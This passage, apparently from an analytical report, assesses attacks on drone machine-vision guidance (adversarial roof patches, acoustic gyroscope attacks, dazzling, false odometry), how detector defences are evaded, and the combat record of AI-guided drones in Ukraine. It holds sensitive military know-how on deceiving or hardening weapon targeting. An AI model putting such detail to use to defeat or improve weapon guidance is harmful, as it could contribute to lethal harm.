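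Most cheap FPV drones have a camera fixed to the frame and no gimbal to disturb, so the attack matters more for larger drones with stabilised cameras, provided a strong enough sound can reach them. Sound can also destabilise a drone by affecting the gyroscopes that keep it level, but Banshee did not switch targets that way.

### Patterns that hide vehicles from above

A pattern on a vehicle's roof, by contrast, is meant to stop automatic target recognition from detecting the vehicle at all. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) reported no known earlier attempt to hide objects in aerial images with such patterns. Outdoor tests since then have given conflicting results.

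The clearest failure to deceive a detector came in a trial led by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, with and without printed patterns in the scene. The photographer shot most of the 22 sequences from about 120 metres up. The researchers ran the film through four versions of a well-known detector, including the ones they had used to design the patterns, and found the patterns "entirely ineffective". Glare, dust and trees interfered with both the detector and the patterns. The team didn't vary the conditions systematically and judged some results by eye.

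Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success from lower heights. They put printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed them from a building about 40 metres high and from a drone at about 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector. Its average confidence that a vehicle was present fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal value, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern.

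Lowering a detector's confidence doesn't necessarily hide a car. If a detector normally scores a car at 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, cutting the score to 75 per cent of its normal value leaves about 0.68, which is still reported. Cutting it to 20 per cent leaves 0.18, which isn't. Woo and Lee give average scores for the outdoor tests but not how often the detector missed the car. They also don't list an outdoor result for a plain printed sheet. In their digital tests, a control sheet on the roof alone reduced confidence by 29 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the adversarial pattern.

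They also found that strips on the ground around the car reduced confidence by 86 per cent in edited pictures, more than any roof pattern. In the street, the roof pattern worked better, probably because it stays in the same place on the car as the car moves. The strips are useless once the car drives off.

Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of a plain object more thoroughly. They simulated an adversarial decal on a vehicle roof and compared it with a control decal of the same size. Against four detectors, the adversarial pattern raised the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control. Between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from having any decal on the roof. The gain was much larger, up to 60 points, against some networks that label every pixel of a picture, but a drone that steers towards a detector's box doesn't depend on such a network.

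In the simulations, the pattern also became much less effective as the camera moved higher or tilted away from vertical. Against one of the pixel-labelling networks, with the camera looking almost straight down, it succeeded 69 per cent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres but only 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. At all heights combined, success fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. A drone approaching at less than 30 degrees above the horizon would be outside the angles at which the pattern worked.

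For a physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to the simulated heights. The decals failed in all 21 usable pairs of pictures. If the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − 0.133)²¹, or 5 per cent. The test therefore makes a higher rate unlikely, but it can't rule out the 12.1 per cent that the simulation predicted.

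The pattern becomes less effective with distance largely because it covers fewer pixels in the camera's image. Woo and Lee's roof pattern was about 1.2 metres long. In the earlier example camera, with 640 pixels across a 90-degree view, it would be about 19 pixels long from 20 metres away, 8 from 50 metres and less than one from 500. A drone that locks on from 500 metres can't record the details meant to mislead it. A pattern could still affect a detector later in the approach, but by then the tracker may already have its template.

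Patterns that only hide vehicles from detectors have almost no effect on target lock that works without one, because the operator picks the truck and the pattern becomes part of the template. A bold decal could even make the truck easier to follow.

### False movement and false positions

False movement in the camera's pictures can make visual odometry calculate the wrong position. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Nemcovsky and colleagues, who put adversarial patterns at fixed places in a scene. In simulation and in real tests, the patterns badly distorted the distance the odometry software calculated. The drone data came from an indoor arena, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025), and the odometry system relied on a trained neural network. Older systems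 that track individual corners and edges don't have the same weakness, though moving objects can mislead them too.

The 2025 paper tests attacks on a system that builds a map while locating itself on it. The attacks don't require knowledge of the system's network, but they alter pixels directly, so a real attacker would need access to the image data inside the drone. Someone with that access could probably alter the flight commands as well.

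None of these experiments tested matching against a stored satellite image. Such matching would normally ignore an attacker's patterned sheet 10 metres square, because the software discards point pairs that don't fit the majority. From 100 metres up, the example camera covers an area of about 200 by 150 metres, and the sheet fills a third of one per cent of it.

To create a false position, an attacker would have to change enough of the ground to make it match another place on the map, and that place would have to be inside the area the software searches. Removing the real match by covering or changing landmarks is easier, and snow had this effect on one of Terlizzi and Fathian's flights. The drone then falls back on odometry and drifts, but the attacker doesn't choose where it ends up.

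### Light aimed at the camera

A projector can create a false object instead of hiding a real one. Xie and colleagues describe an earlier attack that projected images to move the box a tracker draws around its target, but it needed a flat surface nearby and the right lighting. Another attack projected light at the pair of cameras a drone uses to judge depth, and they take its range to be six metres. Both attacks would be hard to use on a battlefield in daylight.

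Dazzling requires less precision. A bright light exceeds what the camera's pixels can measure, so part of the picture turns white and the target's details disappear. The software then has to stop or predict where the target should be.

If the target is stationary, that prediction may be good enough. Suppose a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour is 20 metres from a parked truck and drifting sideways at half a metre per second when dazzling starts. It reaches the truck 1.2 seconds later, 0.6 metres off its aim point. If dazzling starts at 100 metres, the error is 3 metres and the drone could miss. Dazzling should work best when it starts early or when the target moves at the same time. A truck that brakes while the camera is dazzled would cause the same kind of error as one that stops behind trees.

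To dazzle a drone's camera, a defender must also keep the light on a small, fast-moving lens before knowing which drone will attack. The experiments described here give no success rate for dazzling an attack drone, so any estimate of the technique's value in combat rests on physics and guesswork.

### How well the defences work

Consistency checks look for behaviour that a real target wouldn't produce. Xie and colleagues tested three against the umbrella. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the tracker's box changes over ten frames in a way that doesn't fit a pedestrian. VOGUES compares the box with the output of a separate detector and checks whether the person's pose changes naturally. VisionGuard checks the drone's own movement for sudden changes.

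PercepGuard and VOGUES caught most of the ordinary patterns, but the researchers then redesigned the patterns to evade them. PercepGuard's alarm rate fell from 61 to 3 per cent. VOGUES still raised an alarm 52 per cent of the time, but a plain umbrella set it off 66 per cent of the time, so its alarm was of little use in telling whether an attack was under way. The redesigned patterns were nearly as effective as the originals. VisionGuard missed the attack at every setting, including those at which normal following triggered it, although this test used only one simulated attack sequence.

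False alarms also matter on an attack drone. PercepGuard's false-alarm rate in normal tracking was 0.7 per cent. A 30-second approach at 30 frames a second contains 90 separate ten-frame windows. If the rate applies to each window, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.993⁹⁰, or 47 per cent. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce that chance but leave less time to react. The drone also needs a safe response to an alarm. Li and colleagues suggest hovering or landing, which would suit a camera drone better than one carrying explosives near its own troops.

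In simulated attacks with sound, a tracker that corrected for camera movement switched targets in 61 to 69 per cent of trials, compared with 56 to 59 per cent for a simpler tracker of the same kind. The tracker with the correction lost the target less often, so it was more likely to keep following the wrong one. Doubling the frame rate from 30 to 60 pictures a second reduced switching, because the camera turned less between pictures. Li and colleagues also propose soundproofing the gyroscope and comparing its readings with visual odometry, but they don't measure how well either would work.

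| Defence | Attack | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Umbrella | Alarm rate of 61% for ordinary patterns, 3% for redesigned ones |
| VOGUES | Umbrella | Alarm rate of 89% for ordinary patterns, 52% for redesigned ones, 66% for a plain umbrella |
| VisionGuard | Umbrella | Missed the one simulated attack at every setting |
| Correction for camera movement | Sound | 61–69% of trials ended in a switch, against 56–59% without it |
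| Higher frame rate | Sound | Fewer switches, mainly in trackers that compare appearance |

In adversarial training, developers add attacked images, labelled correctly, to a network's training data. Xie and colleagues know of no such training for single-object trackers, and existing methods deal mainly with wrong labels rather than shrinking bounding boxes. For aerial detectors, Woo and Lee recommend training on realistic placements of printed patterns, but they do not test this.

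A thermal camera can expose a printed pattern because ink that changes only visible colour barely changes the heat a surface gives off. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that heat from engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-warmed metal can reveal a vehicle under paint or vegetation, but that special coatings can weaken the contrast. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a patch designed for military use whose heat emission can change on command, so that it can adapt to surroundings where a fixed pattern would stand out.

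Attackers can also target both cameras at once. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on detectors that combine visible and infrared pictures. The attack adds a pattern that resembles rust or dried mud and shifts the vehicle's position in the infrared picture, so the two pictures no longer line up. The researchers made the shift by editing the infrared picture, to imitate the mismatch that occurs when two cameras record a moving object at slightly different times. A painted vehicle can't move its own heat image several pixels to one side, so the experiment is limited evidence of a practical threat.

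The benefit of a second camera also depends on how the software combines the results. Suppose a visible-light camera detects 90 per cent of trucks with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, a thermal camera detects 80 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Trucks found | False alarms | Trucks found if a pattern defeats the visible camera |
|---|---|---|---|
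| Both cameras must detect the truck | 72% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Either camera is enough | 98% | about 5% | 80% |

If a drone accepts a detection from either camera, vehicles are harder to hide from it, but it is easier to lure with a false target. Requiring a detection from both cameras makes the drone harder to lure, but an enemy can then hide a vehicle by defeating just one camera. A drone that attacks without an operator's approval should require both if the aim is to avoid hitting the wrong object.

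### From the test site to the front

Attack drones move much faster than the drones in these experiments. In one recording, the drone approached the umbrella at about 18 kilometres an hour. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes 1.2 seconds to cross the 20 metres over which the umbrella worked well.

| Experiment | Distance from the camera | Time to cover it at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Sound without contact | about 10 cm | less than 0.01 seconds |
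| Umbrella | up to 20 m | 1.2 seconds |
| Patterns on and around cars | about 40–60 m | 2.4–3.6 seconds |
| Jeep trial, no effect | mostly 120 m | 7 seconds |

Deception is still possible during a short exposure. A tracker that produces ten results a second still produces 12 in the last 20 metres, and a few wrong ones could cause a miss. But the attacker has no time to correct a badly aimed umbrella or wait for a better angle. Motion at this speed can also blur fine details.

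The designer of a pattern must also know, or guess, which network the drone uses. Captured drones can provide copies to study, and Xie and colleagues assume that attackers can buy a drone and examine its software. But Ukrainian drones carry modules from many competing companies, and a pattern made for one may have almost no effect on another. A manufacturer can also retrain the network in an update, so a pattern painted on hundreds of vehicles could be useless a month later.

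Few experiments have tested the effect of weather. Woo and Lee compared sun and shade, and Li and colleagues flew by day and at dusk. Rain, fog, mud and soot would change a printed pattern's colours or cover its details. They would also make it harder for the drone to detect the target, so bad weather doesn't clearly favour either side. Adding simulated weather to the design process made Woo and Lee's patterns less effective, even in simulated bad weather.

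Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial pattern is worthwhile only if it works better than simpler methods. A tarpaulin or net hides a vehicle from both people and software, and its effect doesn't depend on which neural network the drone uses. None of the outdoor tests convincingly shows that printed patterns meet that standard as protection against attack drones.

### Can deception replace hijacking?

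As with spoofing, making a drone miss is much easier than making it hit a chosen object. To steer the drone, the attacker must create a particular error and maintain it as the drone's view changes.

The time left also limits how far a drone can swerve. Moving *d* metres sideways in *t* seconds takes a steady acceleration of 2*d*/*t*². If a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour is deceived 20 metres before impact, a shift of 3 metres requires about 4 metres per second squared, which a quadcopter can achieve by tilting about 23 degrees. A shift of 30 metres would require ten times as much, or more than four times the acceleration of gravity. Deception at that range could make the drone miss a person or hit the next vehicle, but couldn't send it to another street.

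Banshee comes closest to steering a target lock, because the attackers chose the second object and the tracker switched to it in most trials. But the objects were only about 1 to 3 metres apart in the pedestrian tests and in adjacent lanes in the vehicle tests. For trackers that search only near the target's last position, the success rate fell sharply as the objects got farther apart. Moving the aim point three metres may save a vehicle from a small charge, but it wouldn't protect a person from shrapnel.

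*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors* describes an attack meant to give full control of a drone over a longer flight. The attacker moves several patterns through the camera's view, choosing each position to produce the steering error wanted at that moment. The method assumes complete knowledge of the drone's neural network. The patterns must also stay in front of the camera, so the attacker would need something that can fly with the drone. Anyone who could keep a second drone that close to an attack drone could ram it instead.

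By falsifying a drone's visual position over a long flight, an attacker could in principle send it almost anywhere, as is possible with a false satellite position. But the attacker would have to alter the ground along the route or tamper with the stored images before launch. The indoor odometry experiment and the attacks on mapping software do not come close to demonstrating such control outdoors.

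Deception is a more realistic substitute for hijacking when the software chooses the target itself. If a drone searches a grid square and attacks whatever most resembles a rocket launcher, someone who puts a convincing dummy launcher in that square can largely choose where the drone strikes. This requires no knowledge of the network, no special pattern and no precise timing, and armies already use decoys in combat. However, a decoy works only inside the search area, so it can't draw the drone to a town 20 kilometres away unless false navigation has first moved the search there.

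## The combat record: what has been fielded and how well it resists jamming

Russia has used onboard vision in combat since 2023 and Ukraine since 2024, whereas most of the deception experiments used civilian drones on test sites. It is hard to establish how well onboard vision resists jamming in combat, because the accounts come from soldiers, manufacturers and ministries, and few include a count of flights.

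### From the Lancet to the Hornet

Russia fielded machine-vision guidance first, on the Lancet-3, a loitering munition (an attack drone that can circle while its operator looks for a target). ISW dates this to mid or late 2023. The Lancet's target lock reportedly malfunctioned that winter, and a video from January 2024 shows the drone swerving away from an armoured vehicle at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris.

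Ukrainian forces demonstrated their own version in March 2024. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the Ukrainian guidance developer Twist Robotics, says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale that month, but that interest had collapsed by June. He says this happened because another company sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, so units set them up badly and soldiers concluded that the guidance didn't work. Sakharchuk was selling a competing product, but the article also reports that soldiers who had paid for such upgrades and been disappointed seldom wanted to pay again.

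Despite this setback, dozens of Ukrainian units were using target-lock drones from The Fourth Law by December 2024, according to Mint's *How Ukraine uses cheap AI-guided drones to deadly effect against Russia*. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, only about half a per cent of that year's total of nearly two million.

In June 2025 ISW concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. Both countries had run into problems with machine vision and had expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. Russian developers had just announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with target lock, and a Ukrainian start-up was testing a "mother drone" meant to carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres.

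Hunder (2025) reported for Reuters in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that by late November Ukraine had rolled out dozens of AI-assisted targeting systems, some of them on thousands of drones. By October 2026, Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 systems based on AI and machine vision, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Рої дронів та "розумна" навігація* (2026).

Most FPV drones probably still fly without machine-vision guidance. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, says in Kakissis (2026), *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, that Ukraine will make more than seven million FPV drones in 2026. If 100,000 of them had target lock, that would be about one in 70. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, finds no reliable numbers but says reports suggest that a small percentage of the millions of drones deployed by both sides have such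 guidance.

Use of medium-range drones grew fastest in 2026. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes relentless attacks by AI-guided drones on Russian supply convoys from the spring onwards. ISW counted 41 medium-range strikes in January, 61 in February and 115 in March, according to Forsal.pl's *Ukraina demoluje logistykę Rosjan jak nigdy. To zasługa dronów Hornet* (2026). RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports 130 analyst-assessed strikes on logistics vehicles alone in May.

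Ukraine's defence ministry reports even faster growth, with successful strikes at more than 50 kilometres up 44-fold since the start of the year. It planned to buy over 100,000 medium-range drones by the end of the year, and purchases by foreign partners would take the total above 200,000. Forsal.pl's *Drony demolują logistykę, ale nie zatrzymują rosyjskiej armii* (2026) sets these figures beside the views of front-line officers. One officer, whose sector the Russians were still attacking without pause, dismissed the excitement as passing media enthusiasm.

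Much of this campaign relies on the Hornet, an American-made drone. A defence source told Janes (2026), a defence-intelligence publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance. If the source is right, the Hornet is the clearest case of onboard vision used on a large scale. Dividing the analysts' strike counts by the number of launches wouldn't give a hit rate, because the figures cover different months and analysts can count only the strikes they learn about.

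American soldiers have also used the Hornet outside this war, in 2026 exercises in Lithuania and Poland, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army deploys combat-proven Hornet strike drone*. During exercises in the Philippines, US forces fired Hornets at targets that imitated Chinese amphibious fighting vehicles, Aeronaut (2026) reports. Neither account gives a hit rate or describes the drone's performance under jamming.

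### What the drones do alone

The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module offers little more than target lock. It is a camera and a small computer that fit where an FPV drone's front camera normally goes, and CSIS puts its price at $50 to $100. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration much like the one CSIS saw, with a battered car instead of the truck.

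The module is designed to take over for the last 500 metres. The company's head of testing says it recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects from hours of combat footage, but a human selects the target. The company ran both demonstrations itself, so they are good evidence of what the module does but not of how often it works under fire.

The Hornet is a small fixed-wing drone from Perennial Autonomy, a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (2026) reports that it costs $5,000, carries a five-kilogram warhead and has a range of up to 200 kilometres. Forsal.pl describes footage from Ukraine's Azov Corps in which the software marks possible targets in green. The operator chooses one, the mark turns red, and the drone flies itself to the target.

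Other accounts describe a smaller role for the operator. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown of Janes says Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them. However, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says people remain significantly involved in every currently deployed system, especially in choosing the target. The same drone could operate with more or less human involvement, depending on its settings and on whether the link holds.

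Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) says the software's precise role is very difficult to know. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that the manufacturer won't disclose even the drone's general specifications. Much of the published technical detail comes from Russian examination of wreckage.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, is more famous but a weaker example of autonomy. Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them near the bases. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports Ukraine's claim that some drones lost contact with their operators and continued to their targets with the help of AI.

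Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that the AI mainly stabilised the drones and supported their operators, and that it made no decisions about targets. The two accounts are compatible, because a drone that loses its link can still follow an aircraft its operator chose. A parked bomber is also unusually easy to follow. With the example camera used earlier, a 45-metre aircraft covers 29 pixels from 500 metres away, compared with four for a six-metre vehicle. Success against parked bombers is therefore weak evidence that the drones could follow moving trucks.

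The most autonomous of these drones is a Russian model that reportedly strikes without an operator's approval. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist observed six of them flying together, with wings in different colours so that the drones could recognise one another. According to ISW, the drone has a range of up to 80 kilometres and carries a three-kilogram warhead, a high-resolution camera, a laser rangefinder and an onboard computer for processing video.

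This is probably the V2U that McAuliffe describes. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered V2Us found an Nvidia computer, and examples from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. The missing hardware is stronger evidence of autonomy than a camera and a processor, because nobody can approve a strike by radio if the drone has no radio. It also leaves no command link to jam. But wreckage doesn't show how often the drone finds a suitable target, and the published descriptions give no hit rate.

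### Hit rates and who reports them

The most widely repeated estimate comes from a CSIS paper, which says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The paper uses "autonomous navigation" to cover several functions, including guidance in the final approach. Its summary does not give the number of flights or the kinds of target behind the estimate.

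| Figure | Who supplied it | Targets | Without guidance | With guidance | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS estimate | Researchers, from interviews | Not specified | 10–20% | 70–80% | None at CSIS, but some interviewees sell guidance |
| FPV operators in CSIS | Front-line operators | Not specified | 10–15%; 30–50% for highly skilled operators | No figure | None stated |
| Jajcay's count | One FPV team member | The team's intended targets | 43% | No figure | None stated |
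| September 2026 trial | Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 | A moving, lightly armoured vehicle on a test range | No figure | Six of seven systems hit at least twice in up to three attempts | The organisers support and buy from the industry |

The baseline hit rate for unguided drones varies from 10 to 50 per cent, depending on the pilots, the targets and the jamming. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, told Euromaidan Press that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. A unit that compared this year's guided drones with last year's unguided ones would therefore underestimate the benefit of guidance. Giving the new modules to the best pilots would inflate the estimate.

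Success rates also depend on what counts as a hit. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a particular point on the target. Jajcay counted hits on the intended target. If a drone lands two metres from a trench, one unit may record a success and another a miss.

CSIS's figures are also not fully consistent. It describes the improvement as three- to four-fold, which matches a rise from 20 per cent to 70 or 80. Elsewhere it says that one or two drones can now do what once took eight or nine. The average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the hit rate, so eight or nine drones imply a starting rate of 11 to 13 per cent, and a rise to 75 per cent would be about six-fold. These are round numbers from people with different experiences and are too rough to treat as measurements.

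Other figures near 80 per cent are easy to confuse with hit rates. CSIS credits the long-range Lyutyi drone with up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian refineries, which leaves out every Lyutyi that failed. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports a claim by Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, that his software identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. This is the software's confidence in recognising a vehicle in a picture, and the drone still has to reach the vehicle and hit it.

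Manufacturers sometimes make much larger claims. Azhnyuk told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". He can't mean hits per drone, because a hit rate that starts at 10 per cent can rise at most ten-fold, to 100 per cent.

### Where the link fails

Two armies could buy the same module and get very different results, because target lock helps only when the link fails after the operator has chosen a target. Suppose a crew launches 100 drones, and that any drone under control until impact hits 80 per cent of the time, whether a pilot or the software is steering. If *a* is the share of drones that lose the link before a lock is possible and *b* the share that lose it afterwards, the lock multiplies the number of hits by

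(1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Sector | Lose the link before a lock is possible | Lose it between then and impact | Hits by hand | Hits with target lock | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little jamming | 5 | 5 | 72 | 76 | 1.1 times |
| Jammers around the target | 10 | 70 | 16 | 72 | 4.5 times |
| Jammers along the front line | 70 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 1.5 times |

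Crews in the last two sectors start with the same poor hit rate, but only those in one sector get results like the ones CSIS reports. Crews in the other lose most of their drones before they can lock onto a target, though a cruise mode like the VGI-9's could save some of the drones.

Jajcay's count gives a rough upper limit on how much machine-vision guidance could have helped one team. The team hit the target on 43 per cent of sorties and lost about 37 per cent to jamming and interference. If all of those losses had happened after the software could have locked on to the target, and the software had never missed, the hit rate would have been 80 per cent, less than double. If half had happened after that point and the software had hit three times in four, the rate would have been 57 per cent. A four-fold gain was impossible because four times 43 per cent is more than 100 per cent.

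Target lock can also help when the radio link holds. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds. A truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 20 to 30 metres in that time, so a pilot steering by delayed video aims at where the truck used to be. Onboard software tracks the truck without the radio delay. Target lock also takes less skill than manual steering, so inexperienced pilots should gain more from it than experts do. CSIS says soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

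Whether the gain is worth the money again depends on the jamming. Makarchuk estimated that simple AI targeting adds about $150 to the cost of a drone. For a $500 drone in the lightly jammed sector, the module raises the cost of a hit from about $690 with manual control to $860. With jammers around the target, it cuts that cost from about $3,100 to $900, but with jammers along the front line, only from $3,100 to $2,700. This helps explain why some pilots told Euromaidan Press that they would rather buy another drone than an expensive attachment.

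### Operators and makers on jamming

The best testimony for target lock comes from pilots who hit a target after losing the link. A pilot from Ukraine's 58th brigade, call sign Mex, told Hunder about a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. He said there was "absolutely no way" to hit it without the guidance. Zhluktenko calls target lock "quite useful" because operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, which is the problem the software was designed to solve. However, we can't tell from individual successes how many similar attempts failed.

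Other soldiers were much less impressed in 2025. Bohdan, a pilot with the 110th brigade, told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tested AI targeting and found it "raw, unfinished tech" that performed badly against vehicles on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia brigade, said it often failed in forests and was most useful when the target was already burning and easy to see. In one operation near Kharkiv, his team switched it on only after the first hit. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by ISW also called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones.

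The complaints from 2025 are mainly about finding and following the target, and few are about jamming. A drone can resist jamming and still miss because its tracker loses a truck among trees. Shipovich said that AI targeting worked best at 40 to 120 kilometres, against fixed, valuable targets such as radars and jamming stations. Ukrainian forces generally avoided it on the front line, where precision matters more and their own troops are close.

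More recent accounts are more favourable, but they don't all agree. Radio Svoboda's approving *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* says the AI picks out a target from a kilometre away that the pilot may not even see. But in the spring of 2026, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces had told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. The two accounts may describe different software, since dozens of systems were in service by then.

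Axe argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. This is plausible for the final approach, and the same software was getting better at moving targets by September 2026, when six of seven systems passed the ministry's trial. But the claim is too strong for FPV drones that lose their radio link before the software locks onto a target.

The Hornet's success is also hard to credit to AI alone. Azov added a terminal for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, which significantly increased the drone's range and resistance to jamming, the military analyst Rob Lee told the Kyiv Independent. Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym*, which relies on Russian analyses of wreckage, reports that the drone also has a control channel on frequencies that Russian troops use for their own radios. Jamming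 that channel would also cut off the troops' radios.

Onboard vision seems to matter most at the end of a Hornet's flight. El HuffPost reports that sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive can make the antenna lose the satellite signal, and target lock then guides the drone. According to Aktuálně.cz, the drone locks on at about half a kilometre and attacks at 200 kilometres an hour, so the software has to work for about nine seconds. Truck-mounted jammers reportedly have no effect.

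A Hornet operator with the call sign Chicago told NV (2026), a Ukrainian news outlet, that better tactics, more experienced crews, closer work with intelligence units and faster decisions had all contributed to the drone's results alongside its technology. Another Ukrainian medium-range drone, the Zozulia, makes greater use of the satellite link. Its crews can fly it from a control room anywhere in Ukraine, according to Farrell (2026), *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*. If satellite internet keeps working over the target area, a drone can resist ground-based jamming with a person still in control.

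A reconnaissance drone's resistance to jamming depends heavily on its radio. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its older X2 drone used fixed frequencies and suffered badly from Russian jamming. Its successor, the X10D, can resist jamming and navigate by camera, at first only below 30 metres and later up to 300. Another American company, Shield AI, tested its V-BAT drone in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers at once. In a second demonstration, the V-BAT flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rockets then struck. Both accounts come from the makers, though the V-BAT's second demonstration was also a combat mission.

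None of this amounts to full autonomy. Defense Daily reports that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told a webinar that technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention remained short of its promise. Her assessment is consistent with the evidence for target lock, which still relies on a person to find the target. In the spring of 2026, Kateryna Stepanenko of ISW said that neither side yet had automatic decision-making. The V2U may be an exception. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has also described a Ukrainian drone that selected targets in Crimea without a link to its pilot, but McAuliffe notes that Ukraine hasn't put it into mass production.

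Some makers don't want full autonomy. Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the guidance company Sine Engineering, rejects it in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. He points out that Tesla has spent ten years and enormous sums on self-driving without producing a car that people can fully trust. A small attack drone has much less computing power than a car, and jamming can cut its connection to a data centre.

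### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone solves the jamming problem without machine-vision software, because a cable replaces its radio link. Hills and buildings don't cut the signal either, so the operator sees a clear picture until impact and can still turn the drone away if the target turns out to be an ambulance.

Russia began fielding fibre-optic drones in 2024 and later used them in retaking most of the territory that Ukraine had seized in Russia's Kursk region. By June 2025 Ukraine was racing to catch up with Russian production. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre-optic control had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. He said Russia had taken the simpler approach and scaled it up.

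The drone has to carry its cable, however, which leaves less capacity for explosive. Ordinary telecommunications fibre is a quarter of a millimetre thick with its coating and weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre. Twenty kilometres weigh 1.4 kilograms without the spool, so a drone that can carry two kilograms has at most 0.6 kilograms left for the explosive. A larger drone can carry more of both, but it costs more and is easier to see.

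The cable can also snag on a branch or snap, and the risk increases with distance. If, purely for illustration, 2 per cent of the drones still connected lost their cable in each kilometre, 82 per cent would still have one after ten kilometres and 67 per cent after twenty. The real rate must differ greatly between an open field and a wood. A drone with both a cable and a target lock could continue if the cable broke during the final approach, but it would have to carry the equipment for both.

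Each fibre-optic drone also needs its own operator for the whole flight, whereas one person could in principle supervise several drones that finish their attacks alone. A Ukrainian drone developer with the call sign Walrus told Euromaidan Press that this would be a significant advantage for an army short of soldiers.

For FPV drones within 10 or 20 kilometres of the crew, fibre-optic control was clearly a better answer to jamming than machine vision in 2025, and it is still safer where the operator may need to change or stop the attack. Fibre-guided drones can't replace the Hornet, because a 150-kilometre cable would weigh about ten kilograms, twice as much as the Hornet's warhead and two-thirds as much as the whole drone.

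## The combat record: wrong targets, decoys and camouflage

A drone that gets through jamming can still hit the wrong target. ISW describes a video from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved into a pile of debris.

The swerve fits a known weakness of trackers that follow a target by its appearance. From a new angle, a heap of scrap may resemble the stored picture more than the vehicle does. SOFX's *Advancements in Autonomous Warfare Show Russian Kamikaze Drone Targeting with AI* describes the incident as a lock that shifted from the vehicle to debris. But the video alone can't establish the cause. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* points out that the box around a target in Lancet videos may mean software was steering the drone, or only that it was highlighting the target for the operator. In the second case, the operator may have missed.

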